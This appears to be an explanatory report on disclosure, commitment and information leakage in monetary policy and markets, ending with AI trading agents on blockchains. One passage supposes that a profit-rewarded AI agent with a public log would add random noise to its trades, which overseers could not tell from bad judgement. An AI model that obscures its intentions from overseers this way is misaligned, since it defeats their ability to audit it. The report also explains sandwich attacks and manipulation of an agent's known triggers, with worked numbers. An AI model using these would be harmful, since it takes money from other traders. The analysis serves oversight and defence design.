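Someone who cared only about the facts would give the announcement a weight of *α*/(*α* + *β*). But it is also a good guide to what others will choose, because they have all seen it. Suppose everybody puts weight *κ* on their private clue and 1 − *κ* on the announcement. A person's best choice is (1 − *r*) times their estimate of *θ* plus *r* times their estimate of the average choice. The weight that this choice puts on the private clue is *β*(1 − *r* + *rκ*)/(*α* + *β*). In equilibrium this must equal *κ* itself, which gives

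*κ* = *β*(1 − *r*)/[*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)].

People therefore act as if their private information were only 1 − *r* times as precise as it really is. The competition to match others is zero-sum in this model, so Morris and Shin leave it out of social welfare and count only the expected squared distance between people's choices and *θ*:

loss = *κ*²/*β* + (1 − *κ*)²/*α* = [*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)²]/[*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)]².

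Differentiating with respect to *α* gives a fraction with a positive denominator and the numerator *β*(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1) − *α*. A slightly more precise announcement therefore increases the loss when

*α*/*β* < (1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1).

The right-hand side is positive only if *r* is above one half, so people must care more about matching each other than about the facts. It is largest at *r* = 0.75, where it equals 1/8. The following table uses *r* = 0.75 and *β* = 10.

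| Precision of the announcement, *α* | Weight people give it | Weight its accuracy deserves | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.100 |
| 1 | 29% | 9% | 0.133 |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.068 |

When the announcement's precision, *α*, is 1, people give it about three times the weight its precision justifies, and their choices are worse on average than if they had heard nothing. The loss peaks at *α* = 1.25, then falls, and at *α* = 5 it is the same as with no announcement. Once the announcement is as precise as each private clue, people still overreact to it but are clearly better off with it.

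Statistical agencies have faced a similar choice. Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from publishing its trade balance monthly to quarterly because errors in the monthly figures were making markets too volatile. Their result also depends on people wanting to agree. Morris and Shin found that people who want to avoid the crowd, like drivers choosing between two bridges, put too much weight on their private information instead.

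Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but argued that the harmful case hardly ever occurs. The critical ratio never exceeds 1/8, so harm requires the variance of the announcement's error to be more than eight times that of a private person's error. Central banks spend far more than any individual on collecting and analysing data, and Svensson cites evidence that the Fed's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. He also compared making an announcement with staying silent. The announcement is better whenever *α* exceeds *β*(2*r* − 1), which is always less than *β*, so an announcement at least as precise as private information is always better than silence.

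Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but questioned the underlying assumption that the central bank's errors are independent of everyone else's. A bank that spends months shaping what markets believe and then learns about the economy partly from market prices may mostly be observing beliefs it created. In their example, private clues share a common error, and the bank has one reading that contains this error and another that does not. Suppose the error is twice as strong in the bank's first reading as in the private clues. If the bank publishes its best estimate, which combines both readings, the expected loss is 0.389. If it publishes only the second reading, which is half as precise as the best estimate, the loss is 0.347. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the error is equally strong in the first reading and the private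 clues, in which case publishing the best estimate reduces the loss to 0.2. The two sides disagree about how far a central bank shares the market's mistakes, and neither measured this.

### Why a credible announcement may have to be vague

Morris and Shin's announcer is honest, but a central bank may have reason to mislead. Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, argued that such a bank can still communicate something if it announces ranges instead of exact figures. Conlon's *Can the government talk cheap?* sets out the arithmetic for a Fed with an exchange-rate target *T* that the public does not know. The Fed will later have to balance this target against another for interest rates, so it will do only half of what it would like people to expect now. It therefore wants them to believe that its target is 2*T*, so if the true target is 4, it would like to announce 8. People know this, so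 they will not believe an exact figure.

Suppose the target is somewhere between 0 and 35, and the Fed can announce only one of three ranges: 0 to 1, 1 to 6, or 6 to 35. People who hear a range assume its midpoint, which is 0.5, 3.5 or 20.5. If the target is 4, the Fed wants people to believe it is 8. The true range leads them to believe 3.5, which is 4.5 too low, while the next range up leads them to believe 20.5, which is 12.5 too high. The Fed prefers to tell the truth because either false range would leave beliefs further from 8. The boundaries between ranges follow from Stein's condition that the Fed must be indifferent between neighbouring ranges when its target is on the boundary. At a target of 6, for instance, it wants people to believe 12, and both midpoints are 8.5 away.

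Conlon objects that nothing prevents the Fed from inventing a fourth range. With a target of 4, it could announce "6 to 10". If people took this literally, they would believe the target was 8, as the Fed wished, but they would soon stop believing any of its ranges. The scheme works only if an unfamiliar announcement makes people change their beliefs abruptly, which Conlon finds implausible. Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, suggests that they might do so if they took unusual wording as a sign that something had gone badly wrong.

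A central bank can also communicate precisely by acting. Hoerova, Monnet and Temzelides argue in *Money Talks* (2009) that investors may rationally ignore an announcement but believe a change in the interest rate, because the change distorts the economy in ways the bank would rather avoid.

### Less guidance from the Federal Reserve in 2026

The Fed has recently moved away from guidance. Kevin Warsh, who became its chair in May 2026, thinks markets have come to rely on it too heavily and that it works better in crises and downturns. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the statement after his first meeting in June had 132 words, down from 341 in April, and gave no hint about the next move. According to Fortune (2026), Warsh also objects that some kinds of guidance hold the Fed to a set course when it should be free to react. An Odyssean promise does limit the Fed in this way, but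 Warsh's example was a chart of policymakers' individual projections, which are only forecasts. In November, Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that Warsh was also reducing how often the committee votes on rates.

On the day of the June statement, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from 4.43% to 4.49% and the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 1.2%. The two-year yield, which follows expectations of the Fed more closely, rose from 4.05% before the meeting to 4.16% the next day. The Fed was still publishing projections, however. Global Finance's *Fed scraps forward guidance under chair Kevin Warsh* reports that Warsh withheld his own projection while the other 18 policymakers submitted theirs, and that nine of them expected at least one rate increase in 2026. Investors may have responded to the prospect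 of higher rates rather than to the lack of guidance.

Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study by the economists Aeimit Lakdawala, Jinyoung Seo and Myungkyu Shim of how government bond prices moved around Fed announcements from 1994 to 2025. They found that markets reacted more strongly to news about future rates when the guidance was more precise. Guidance works by producing a reaction, so a strong one is not harmful in itself. In the economists' model, the harm comes from large swings in bond prices, which change the wealth of households that own bonds and therefore how much they spend. But precise guidance also helps people in the model tell a temporary change in rates from a lasting one.

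Rugaber quotes George Pearkes, a strategist who says guidance has reduced volatility and lowered borrowing costs, and who estimates that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without it. Both views can be right if guidance makes surprises rarer but markets respond more sharply to those that remain.

### Promises by AI agents

An AI agent could also intervene by announcement. For example, a fund's trading agent might try to support a token's price just by declaring that it will buy whenever the price falls below $10. Like the Fed's committee, the agent could still do something else when the time came. Its reputation is also likely to be a weaker guarantee than a central bank's. The agent's operator can replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight, and outsiders may not know whether the new version will keep the old one's promises.

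Software offers something closer to Odysseus's rope, because an operator can hand the money to a separate program that buys automatically at $10 and that neither the operator nor the agent can change. Claude's standing order to sell its bitcoin at $111,000 was looser, because its exit plan also let it give up the trade earlier. A binding order is more credible, but it has the drawback Warsh sees in guidance. If the token turns out to be worthless, the program will keep buying it at $10 until the money runs out, and anyone who has read the promise can sell to it.

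An agent's wording of its promise affects whether a log can show that it kept it. To check a promise to buy below $10, an overseer needs the agent's trades and the market price at each moment. A monthly total would not be enough, because the agent might have waited until the price had recovered. A promise to buy "unless the risk becomes excessive" is harder to check, since the overseer also needs to know what the agent observed and how it estimated the risk at the time. Evans's proposal for the Fed included both kinds of condition, an unemployment figure that anyone could look up and an inflation forecast that involved judgement.

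The log can be made public later. Bassetto assumes that the public learns one period later what the central bank knew, which makes a broken promise easier to detect, but his argument also holds for longer finite delays. An agent can therefore announce its promise now and publish the detailed evidence after the sensitive period.

If the occasion for keeping a promise never arises, as with the ECB's promised bond purchases, a log can't show whether the promise would have been kept. An overseer of an AI agent can run a copy of it through a simulated crash and see whether it buys, which nobody could do with the ECB's Governing Council. The result is informative only if the operator is using the same version and the agent would act in a real crash as it did in the simulated one.

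## Reported trades and announced orders in securities markets

A trader who has learned something about a company profits from it only while others do not know it, whereas a central bank that gives guidance needs people to know its plans. A record of the trader's trades can therefore give the advantage away. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the model economists still use to work out how much a trade reveals.

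### How an informed trader hides

Kyle's model has one trader, the *insider*, who knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Other people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and the model treats their combined order as random. Market makers see only the sum of that order and the insider's. Competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that sum.

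Let *v* be the true value. Everyone except the insider regards it as a draw from a normal distribution with mean *p₀* and standard deviation *σᵥ*. The random traders' combined order is *u*, which has mean zero and standard deviation *σᵤ* (selling counts as negative). The insider sees *v* but not *u*, and orders *x* shares. Suppose the market makers raise the price by *λ* for each share of net buying, so that the price is *p₀* + *λ*(*x* + *u*). This *λ* is the *price impact* and does the same job as *k* in the simple model at the start. Because *u* is zero on average, the insider expects a profit of

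(*v* − *p₀* − *λx*)*x*,

which is largest at *x* = (*v* − *p₀*)/(2*λ*). The insider therefore buys *β* = 1/(2*λ*) shares for every dollar by which the share is underpriced. This *β* is the insider's *trading intensity*, and has nothing to do with the precision in Morris and Shin's model.

The market makers know that the insider reasons this way. The usual formula for estimating one normal variable from another tells them to set *λ* = *βσᵥ*²/(*β*²*σᵥ*² + *σᵤ*²). Only one pair of positive values satisfies both conditions:

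*β* = *σᵤ*/*σᵥ* and *λ* = *σᵥ*/(2*σᵤ*).

Suppose that *p₀* is $100, *σᵥ* is $10 and *σᵤ* is 1,000 shares. Then *β* is 100 shares per dollar and *λ* is half a cent per share. If the share is really worth $110, the insider buys 1,000 shares, the price rises to $105 on average, and the expected profit is $5,000. The actual profit depends heavily on the random traders' orders. If they sell 1,000 shares, the two orders cancel, the price stays at $100 and the insider makes $10,000. If they buy 1,000, the price rises to $110 and the insider makes nothing.

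Averaged over all possible values of the share, the insider's profit is *σᵥσᵤ*/2. It comes entirely from the random traders, since the market makers break even. The price reveals half of the insider's information, in the sense that outsiders' uncertainty about the share's value, measured by variance, falls by half. If the market makers could see the insider's order separately, they would work out the value of $110 at once and the profit would disappear.

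### Publishing each trade afterwards

US law requires company officers, directors and large shareholders to report trades in their own company's shares. In *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001) asked how Kyle's insider would trade over several rounds if each order became public before the next one. Their model is the closest formal analogue to an agent whose log is published online after every action.

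Once orders are published, the insider can no longer use Kyle's rule. At 100 shares per dollar, anyone who read about an order for 1,000 shares would conclude that the share was worth exactly $110, and the market makers would then trade any quantity at that price. An insider who knew the share was worth only $90 could buy 1,000 shares to mislead them, then sell an unlimited number at $110. Market makers who understood this would not rely on the published orders to set their price.

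Huddart and colleagues found that the insider instead adds a random number of shares to the order, which they call *dissimulation*. *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the solution for any number of rounds. The solution for two rounds, with random traders whose orders have standard deviation *s* in each round, is as follows.

- In the first round the insider orders *x₁* = (*v* − *p₀*)*s*/(√2 *σᵥ*) + *z*, where *z* is random with variance *s*²/2.
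- After reading the order, the public revises its estimate of the share's value to *m* = *p₀* + *x₁σᵥ*/(√2 *s*).
- In the second round the insider orders *x₂* = (*v* − *m*)√2 *s*/*σᵥ*, with nothing random added, because there are no later profits to protect.
- The price impact in both rounds is *λ* = *σᵥ*/(2√2 *s*).

Half of the variance of the first order is disguise. Trading at random looks like a waste of money, but the insider loses nothing by it. Let *d* be *v* − *p₀*. Publication moves the public's estimate by 2*λ* per share, exactly twice the price impact, so the expected profits from the two rounds add up to

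(*d* − *λx₁*)*x₁* + (*d* − 2*λx₁*)²/(4*λ*) = *d*²/(4*λ*).

The size of the first order doesn't affect the insider's total expected profit, because whatever they gain by buying more now, they lose later when the price reflects more information. They are therefore willing to choose the size at random.

With the earlier numbers, *s* is 1,000 shares and a share is worth $110. If *z* is zero, the insider buys 707 shares and makes about $5,300. Publication raises the public estimate to $105, and the insider makes another $1,770 in the second round. If *z* is −1,000, the insider sells 293 shares they know are underpriced and loses about $3,230. The public estimate falls to about $97.93. The insider then buys 1,707 shares and makes about $10,300, for the same total of roughly $7,070. Over all possible values, the first trade goes in the wrong direction a quarter of the time.

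The next table compares this with Kyle's own two-round model, in which the orders stay secret.

| | Secret orders | Published orders |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise per 1,000 shares, first round | $4.62 | $3.54 |
| Price rise per 1,000 shares, second round | $4.16 | $3.54 |
| Share of the original variance left before the second round | 69% | 50% |
| Share left after the second round's trading | 35% | 25% |
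| Insider's average total profit | about $8,780 | about $7,070 |

Publication reduces the insider's profit by 19% despite the disguise, and prices become more accurate sooner. The random traders gain what the insider loses. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011), which considers several insiders, also finds that publication speeds up price discovery, and that the insiders trade more intensely. An operator who complains that a public log reduces an agent's profits may therefore be right, while the people who trade with the agent are better off.

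The loss grows with the number of rounds. In Kim and Choi's comparison, which holds the total amount of random trading fixed, publication halves both the insider's profit and the price impact in the limit of continuous trading. The disguise also grows, from 90% of the variance of the first order with ten rounds to 99% with 100 rounds. A reader of a public log of such trades would learn very little about what the trader believed at the start, even if every entry were accurate. An AI agent that is rewarded for profit and must publish every trade would have the same reason to add noise to its trades. An overseer could not tell this noise from bad judgement without also seeing the agent's private estimate of the value. If the log goes only to the overseer, and nobody leaks it, the agent has no reason to add the noise.

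Real insiders seem to think about who reads their reports and when. Wintoki and co-authors found that corporate insiders spread their trades over a longer period when their advantage was likely to last, and tried to preserve it by reporting trades after the market closed. This is evidence of strategic timing, but it does not show that anyone trades at random to confuse readers, which would be hard to detect from outside.

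A rule change in August 2002, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission shortened insiders' reporting deadline to two business days, provides some evidence on the other side of the market. Kim and Choi's model predicts that publication helps most where few market makers compete. In the model, publication reduces the price impact by 57% with three market makers and by 50% under perfect competition. They tested this prediction on 4,046 stocks from March to December 2002, using the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell. After the change, spreads fell more for stocks with fewer market makers, as predicted. But the average spread was 2.50% both before and after, and all the stocks came under the new deadline on the same day, so there were no unaffected stocks to compare them with. Share prices also became more volatile that autumn, which may have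 hidden an improvement.

### Announcing an order in advance

Some traders go further and announce an order before they place it, which is called *sunshine trading*. This can be cheaper than secrecy if the order isn't based on private information and others believe that. Suppose a pension fund, which buys when contributions arrive and sells when it has pensions to pay, accounts for half the variance of the random orders in the one-round example. Each share it buys raises the price by half a cent, because the market makers can't distinguish its orders from the insider's. This costs the fund $2,500 on average. If the fund announces the order and the reason for it, the market makers can subtract the order from the total and not adjust the price for it, so the cost falls to zero.

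Other traders may be worse off. The insider now has less random trading to hide in, so the market makers raise *λ* from 0.50 to 0.71 cents per share to protect themselves. The remaining random traders' losses rise from $2,500 to about $3,540, and the insider's profit falls from $5,000 to the same amount.

The cost reaches zero only because Kyle's market makers do not mind risk and can absorb any quantity. The US Treasury announces the date and size of each bond auction in advance and sells on a regular schedule, yet Lou, Yan and Zhang (2013), in *Anticipated and Repeated Shocks in Liquid Markets*, found that the prices of Treasury securities fell in the few days before auctions and recovered shortly afterwards. They estimated the cost to the Treasury at between 0.09% and 0.18% of the amount sold, or more than half a billion dollars on notes alone in 2007. They link this pattern to dealers'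 limited capacity to bear risk and to investors who are slow to move their money.

The danger is greater for a trader who is forced to sell. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models what happens when others know that a trader needs to sell, such as a hedge fund running out of collateral for its loans. The others sell too, and buy back afterwards. Suppose the price starts at $100, each share sold lowers it by one cent, each share bought raises it by one cent, and a fund must sell 1,000 shares. If the fund sells alone, the price falls to $90 and the fund receives an average of $95 per share. If rivals sell 500 shares first, they receive an average of $97.50, and the fund then sells from $95 down to $85, for an average of $90. The rivals buy back their 500 shares at an average of $87.50, which returns the price to $90. They make $5,000, and the fund receives $5,000 less than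 if it had sold alone.

In this example the price *overshoots* before ending where it would have ended anyway. The overshoot can do further damage if it forces somebody else to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that a crisis can spread this way across traders and markets, and that a trader can profit by setting off another's crisis.

Neither fund has private information about the share, so that cannot explain why publicity helps the pension fund and hurts the hedge fund. Much depends on who can buy. If many investors are ready to buy once the price falls below what they think the share is worth, rivals who sell early will not push it down far, and an announcement gives those investors time to arrive. If only a few large traders have the money, they do better by waiting for the forced seller. It also matters whether the seller can stop. Betting on the pension fund's trade is risky because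 the fund can postpone if the price moves against it, but rivals can count on the hedge fund's orders because it has to sell.

The argument over visible positions on Hyperliquid is partly about which of these cases is more common. Yan's traders are like the pension fund, because they have no hidden information and many market makers compete for their orders. Zhao was thinking of traders more like the hedge fund, whom the exchange would force to sell at a known price. An AI agent with a fixed instruction to sell when its loss reaches a set size puts itself in the hedge fund's position by choice.

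### What dealers could infer about the Federal Reserve's purchases

A buyer can announce much about its orders and keep its decision rule confidential. The Federal Reserve did so after the financial crisis, when it bought government bonds to lower long-term interest rates, a policy called *quantitative easing*. In *Quantitative easing auctions of Treasury bonds*, Song and Zhu (2018) examined 139 auctions between November 2010 and September 2011, in which the Fed bought about $780 billion of bonds.

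Only 18 to 20 large banks and brokers, the *primary dealers*, could sell to the Fed directly. Each month the Fed published a schedule with the date of every auction, the range of maturities it would buy, and the minimum and maximum total it would buy. It did not announce how much of any particular bond it wanted. Each dealer could submit up to nine offers per bond, and the Fed paid the winners the prices they had asked. An average auction covered 25 bonds, of which the Fed bought 15. To choose among them, it compared each offer with the price its confidential model gave for that bond, and favored bonds that were cheap relative to the model.

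Dealers could guess which bonds the Fed's model would favour without seeing it, because such models are routine in bond trading and rely mainly on market prices. Song and Zhu also lacked the Fed's model, so they built their own using a standard method and measured each bond's *cheapness*, the percentage by which its market price was below the model's price. When a bond was cheaper by 0.23 percentage points (one standard deviation), the Fed bought about $276 million more of it, compared with an average purchase of about $410 million per bond. It also paid 2.6 cents more per $100 of face value, relative to market prices. Song and Zhu conclude that dealers could partly predict which bonds the Fed valued and charged it more for them.

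Their theoretical section explains why a dealer's price depends on what the buyer will pay. In their model, each dealer has its own cost of supplying a bond and knows the highest price the Fed will accept. For example, if costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 cents and two dealers compete, their formula implies that a dealer with a cost of 20 cents asks 44 cents if the Fed will pay up to 50, and 59 cents if it will pay up to 90. With 20 dealers competing, the same dealer asks 24 cents in both cases, so knowing the Fed's limit barely helps it. Real dealers are less evenly matched because each can supply only the bonds it can find. Fed officials suggested to Song and Zhu that the worst prices might have come from dealers who controlled much of the supply of a particular bond.

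The total cost was modest. The Fed paid on average 0.71 cents per $100 more than the market asking price, usually measured half an hour after the auction closed, or about $55 million. Measured against prices at 3:30 p.m., the difference was 2.73 cents, or $213 million. For comparison, the average gap between buying and selling prices for these bonds was 2.56 cents, and the Treasury paid 4.38 cents over the market price when it bought back its own bonds in 2000–2002. Dealers' ability to infer the Fed's preferences may not fully explain the cost of the cheaper bonds. Such bonds may be harder to obtain, which would raise their price even if dealers knew nothing about those preferences. Song and Zhu allowed for this with several measures of scarcity, but they could not see the offers that the Fed rejected.

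The five most profitable dealers sold about half of the bonds and made $59 million, more than the total for all dealers, because the rest together lost a little. These five were better at finding the bonds that the Fed wanted, but did not charge much more for a given bond. For each extra hundredth of a percent of cheapness, each of them sold the Fed about $2.5 million more of a bond, compared with $0.2 million for each of the others.

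The Fed released its records in stages. Within minutes of each auction it published how much of each bond it had bought, and at the end of each monthly period it published average and highest prices. Two years after each quarter it released every winning offer with the dealer's name, as a 2010 law required. If dealers had learned the Fed's rule from the early releases, the Fed's costs should have risen from one auction to the next, but Song and Zhu found no such trend. The dealers may have understood the rule from the beginning. The final release came too late to help anyone bid in those auctions, but it allowed outsiders to discover how concentrated the profits were.

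The Bank of England ranked offers on market prices alone. Dealers therefore had no internal model to predict, but the Bank also couldn't use such a model to find and buy underpriced bonds.

### When the price already includes the rescue

An agent that learns from prices has a different problem, because those prices partly reflect what other people expect the agent to do. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) studies regulators and company directors who use a share price to decide whether a firm needs help. If traders expect help, the price adjusts in anticipation and may reveal less about the firm.

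Suppose a supervisor wants to give support worth $20 per share to any bank whose shares would be worth less than $50 on their own. If traders expect this, a bank worth $45 trades at $65. A healthy bank worth $65, which will get no support, trades at the same price, so a supervisor who looks only at the price cannot tell the two apart. If the supervisor therefore decides to help neither, the weak bank's price drops to $45. The supervisor could then infer that the bank needs help, and traders expecting that help would bid the price back up to $65. No price is consistent with the supervisor's plan, for the same reason that no forecast could come true when every driver switched bridges at 50%.

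The supervisor can solve this problem with better information of its own. In this example, the two banks that share a price differ in value by $20. If an inspection narrows a bank's value to a range of $15, the supervisor can tell which of the two it is and use the price to determine its exact value. If the inspection leaves a range of $30, the price may not be enough to tell them apart. In a version of the paper subtitled *The Case of Bank Supervision*, Goldstein, Bond and Prescott conclude more generally that supervisors can act on market prices only when the gap between what they know and what the market knows is not too large. Prices are therefore a poor substitute for inspections, although people often propose using them that way. A supervisor may also learn different things from a bank's shares than from its bonds.

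This result assumes that traders already know the bank's true value, but they may not bother to find out. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, showed that a government that learns from prices may weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. A speculator who learns that a bank is in trouble would normally bet against its shares. But heavy selling lowers the price, and a low price may prompt a rescue that makes the bet fail. The more reliably the government responds to the price, the less speculators gain from trading on bad news. In the later version, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, Bond and Goldstein conclude that it is best for a government to limit transparency in some dimensions.

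An AI agent that supports a price whenever it falls too far would face both difficulties. Its log would make them worse if readers could learn the threshold from it, because the price just above the threshold would then reflect the agent's expected support as much as the asset's value. The analogy is closest when the agent has little information besides the price. An agent that also reads a company's accounts or inspects software code is more like the supervisor with the narrow range.

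### Known triggers

In Bond and Goldstein's model, the speculators stay away and the agent gets less information than it wanted. People who know what triggers an agent's purchases may instead give it false information. An asset's owner can gain by creating the conditions under which the agent buys it. This differs from dissimulation, where a trader disguises their own knowledge and the market makers allow for the disguise. The manipulator only needs to know the agent's rule, and may know nothing about the asset's value.

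Let *h* be the number of units the manipulator holds, *g* the price rise that the agent's response will cause, and *c* the cost of moving the agent's input far enough. Ignoring the risk of getting caught, manipulation pays when

*hg* > *c*.

For example, if someone holds 10,000 units and the agent's purchase would raise the price by 50 cents, they can spend up to $5,000 to trigger the purchase without losing money. Uncertainty about the trigger lowers that limit. If they think their guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, the limit falls to $1,250.

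Secrecy is therefore one of several defences, and probably not the most dependable, since dealers could predict much of what the Fed's confidential model would favour. An operator can increase *c* by making the agent rely on several independent sources, or on averages over a long period, so that a brief disturbance in one market has little effect. It can reduce *g* by limiting how much the agent buys at once. Both measures have drawbacks. For example, an agent that waits for a long average will respond late to a real emergency.

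To find out whether somebody manipulated an agent, an overseer needs a record of the agent's inputs as well as its trades. The trades would show that the agent bought at a bad moment, and the inputs would show whether the price it relied on had departed from prices elsewhere just beforehand. An outsider could use the same inputs, together with the agent's responses, to find the trigger, so the case for confidential disclosure is stronger here than for a record of completed trades. If the operator varies the trigger at random to make it harder to guess, the agent has to log the value that applied each time. Otherwise the overseer cannot tell a deliberate variation from a malfunction.

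## AI trading agents on public blockchains

A *blockchain* is a record of transactions that many computers keep together, using rules to agree on its contents without a central operator. Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether exist as entries in these records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that blockchains do not keep data confidential by default. On most of them, anyone can look up the time, size and price of a completed trade and the account that made it. An AI agent's trades on these blockchains are therefore public whether or not its operator wants them to be.

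The operator still has some control over what outsiders learn before a trade is completed. If outsiders see a *pending order*, which the agent has sent but the blockchain has not yet carried out, they can trade ahead of it. If they know the agent's *strategy*, they can work out its orders before it sends them. No one can trade ahead of a *completed trade*, but a long series of completed trades may reveal the strategy.

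### Sandwich attacks

The Ethereum blockchain adds a new *block* of transactions about every 12 seconds. An ordinary transaction first waits in a public queue, the *mempool*, where anyone can read it. Traders can pay for an earlier position in the block, so someone who sees a pending purchase can buy first.

Many blockchain exchanges use an *automated market maker*, a program that holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by a formula. In the common *constant-product* design, the product of the two amounts must stay the same after every trade, ignoring fees. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $10,000. The product is 10 million, and a very small purchase costs $10 per token. If an agent buys 50 tokens, 950 remain, and the pool must then hold 10,000,000/950 = $10,526.32, so the agent pays $526.32.

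An attacker who sees this order can buy 50 tokens first, for the same $526.3. The agent's purchase then takes the pool from 950 tokens to 900, which costs $584.8. The attacker sells 50 tokens back to the pool for $584.8, gaining about $58.5, the amount the agent overpaid. This is called a *sandwich attack* because the attacker trades both before and after the victim. The attacker doesn't need a view on what the token is worth and may hold it for only a few seconds.

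Traders can defend themselves with a price limit. If the agent refuses to pay more than 5% above $526.3, the attacker can buy only about 23.5 tokens first and gains $26.3. A tighter limit reduces the attacker's gain but makes the order fail more often when the price moves for reasons unrelated to an attack. Exchange fees protect small orders. At a fee of 0.05% per trade, buying and selling costs the attacker about 0.1% of the money used, so in this pool it is unprofitable to attack a purchase of less than about half a token.

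*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counted about 1.79 million sandwich attacks on publicly visible Ethereum orders between July 2023 and June 2026. The attackers used 195 automated traders and profited before fees 98.9% of the time. Anyone can find such attacks afterwards in the public record. But to judge whether an agent's operator was careless, an overseer also needs the agent's log, which can show how the agent sent the order and why it chose its price limit.

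### Private routes and their leaks

The obvious remedy is to keep orders out of the public queue. Some services send them directly to *block builders*, the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks. Others run *order-flow auctions*, in which outside traders see details of an order and bid for the right to trade immediately after it. That next trade may be profitable because a large purchase can leave the price in one pool out of line with other pools. The order's sender receives part of the proceeds. Heimbach and colleagues found that the share of Ethereum trades sent through the public queue fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026.

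Attacks may have driven some of this change. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) found that 37% of victims started using a private route within 60 days of their first attack, and that the figure rose to 54% after a seventh attack. But the study did not compare victims with similar traders who had not been attacked. The private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from about 32% to 50% over the four months studied, so some victims would probably have switched anyway.

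Private routes seem to protect traders on Ethereum. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 attacks on private orders in the three years they studied, about one for every 58 on public orders. (Mancino and Rezzoli counted 2,932 in November and December 2024 alone, but gaps in the data led them to classify some public orders as private.) The attackers on private orders also had poorer information. Their first purchase typically came 58 transactions before the victim's, compared with one for attacks on public orders, and they profited 91.9% of the time. Heimbach and colleagues traced all seven bots involved to a single operator.

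About 63% of the victims' orders had passed through at least one of four auction services. The records are incomplete and do not prove that the attacker obtained the orders there, but the services' designs show how the attacker could have done so. MEV-Share publishes selected details of each order with a scrambled version of its identifier. MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys and removes sensitive details such as the trader's price limit. If a trader sends the same order to both, an attacker can scramble the identifiers from MEVBlocker in the same way and look for a match on MEV-Share. A match shows that the order is real, and combining the two descriptions may reveal more than either service meant to disclose. Blink, which appears in many of the later cases, shows complete orders to traders it has approved, so its users have to trust those traders.

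Private orders also leak by accident. Ethereum's computers sometimes discard a block after one of them has broadcast it, and anyone can then read the orders inside. Attackers sandwiched 2,875 orders exposed this way. When an order had appeared only in the discarded block, the median attack earned $37 after fees. When the order had also reached the public queue, competition among attackers reduced the median profit to one cent.

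Solana, another blockchain, forwards orders to the few computers that will produce the next blocks instead of holding them in a public queue. Even so, Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million attacks there, worth about $345 million after fees. Until early 2025, attacks were unusually common in blocks from particular operators. Organisations that direct investors' money to operators then cut off many of the suspected ones, and the pattern faded. About 20,000 attacks a day continued, with victims concentrated among users of a few trading apps. The researchers could not tell whether the apps leaked orders or attracted trades that were easier to attack.

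Encrypting orders until they are in a block would close many of these gaps, although an app could still leak an order before encrypting it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agents' security in commerce, recommends private routes and tight price limits, but notes that adding such defences can slow an agent down and reduce its returns.

### What a published strategy gives away

Sending orders privately cannot protect an agent if others can calculate its next order. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for *collective investment algorithms*, or CoinAlgs, which are trading programs shared by a community of investors. One example is ai16z, an AI-run fund whose token reached a total market value of $2.7 billion, although the fund never managed more than $22.9 million. Fábrega and colleagues argue that publishing a program's strategy lets outsiders take its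 profits, while keeping the strategy secret lets insiders take them. All seven AI-run funds they examined kept their strategies secret.

Disclosure of an AI agent's next trade can be divided into four levels. The public may know nothing, which two assets the agent will exchange, which of the two it will buy, or the whole trade including the amount. Outsiders can learn the whole trade without reading the agent's code or understanding its reasons if they can run a copy of the agent or ask it what it would do in any situation.

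Fábrega and colleagues measure privacy by comparing the probability the public would give each possible trade with the probability the strategy gives it. They add up the absolute differences and divide by two to get the *total variation distance*, then average the result over different market conditions. Suppose an agent can buy or sell either of two tokens for dollars, in amounts of 10 or 50, so it has eight possible trades. Its strategy is certain to choose one of them, while the public considers every trade it cannot rule out equally likely.

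| What the public learns | Trades it cannot rule out | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0.875 |
| The two assets | 4 | 0.75 |
| The assets and the direction | 2 | 0.5 |
| The whole trade | 1 | 0 |

This measures uncertainty, not money. Someone who knows the direction but not the amount is far from perfect prediction in the table, but may still know enough to trade profitably.

Suppose an insider can predict the agent's trades perfectly and an outsider knows only what is public. In separate simulations with the same starting point, each places trades before and after the agent's. Fábrega and colleagues call the agent's algorithm unfair if the insider has a real chance of making more than any outsider could. They prove that an unfair algorithm must be private to some degree, because if the public could predict the trades as well as the insider, an outsider could follow the insider's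 plan and earn the same amount.

The reverse does not hold, because some secrets are worthless. For example, an insider gains little from knowing about trades too small to attack. The theorem also gives no estimate of how much an insider can take. "Fair" here means only that insiders have no advantage over strangers, so a fully published strategy counts as fair even if strangers take nearly all of its profit. Traditional investment firms also keep their strategies secret, but their investors have legal protection against insiders.

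### Can an attacker force the agent to share?

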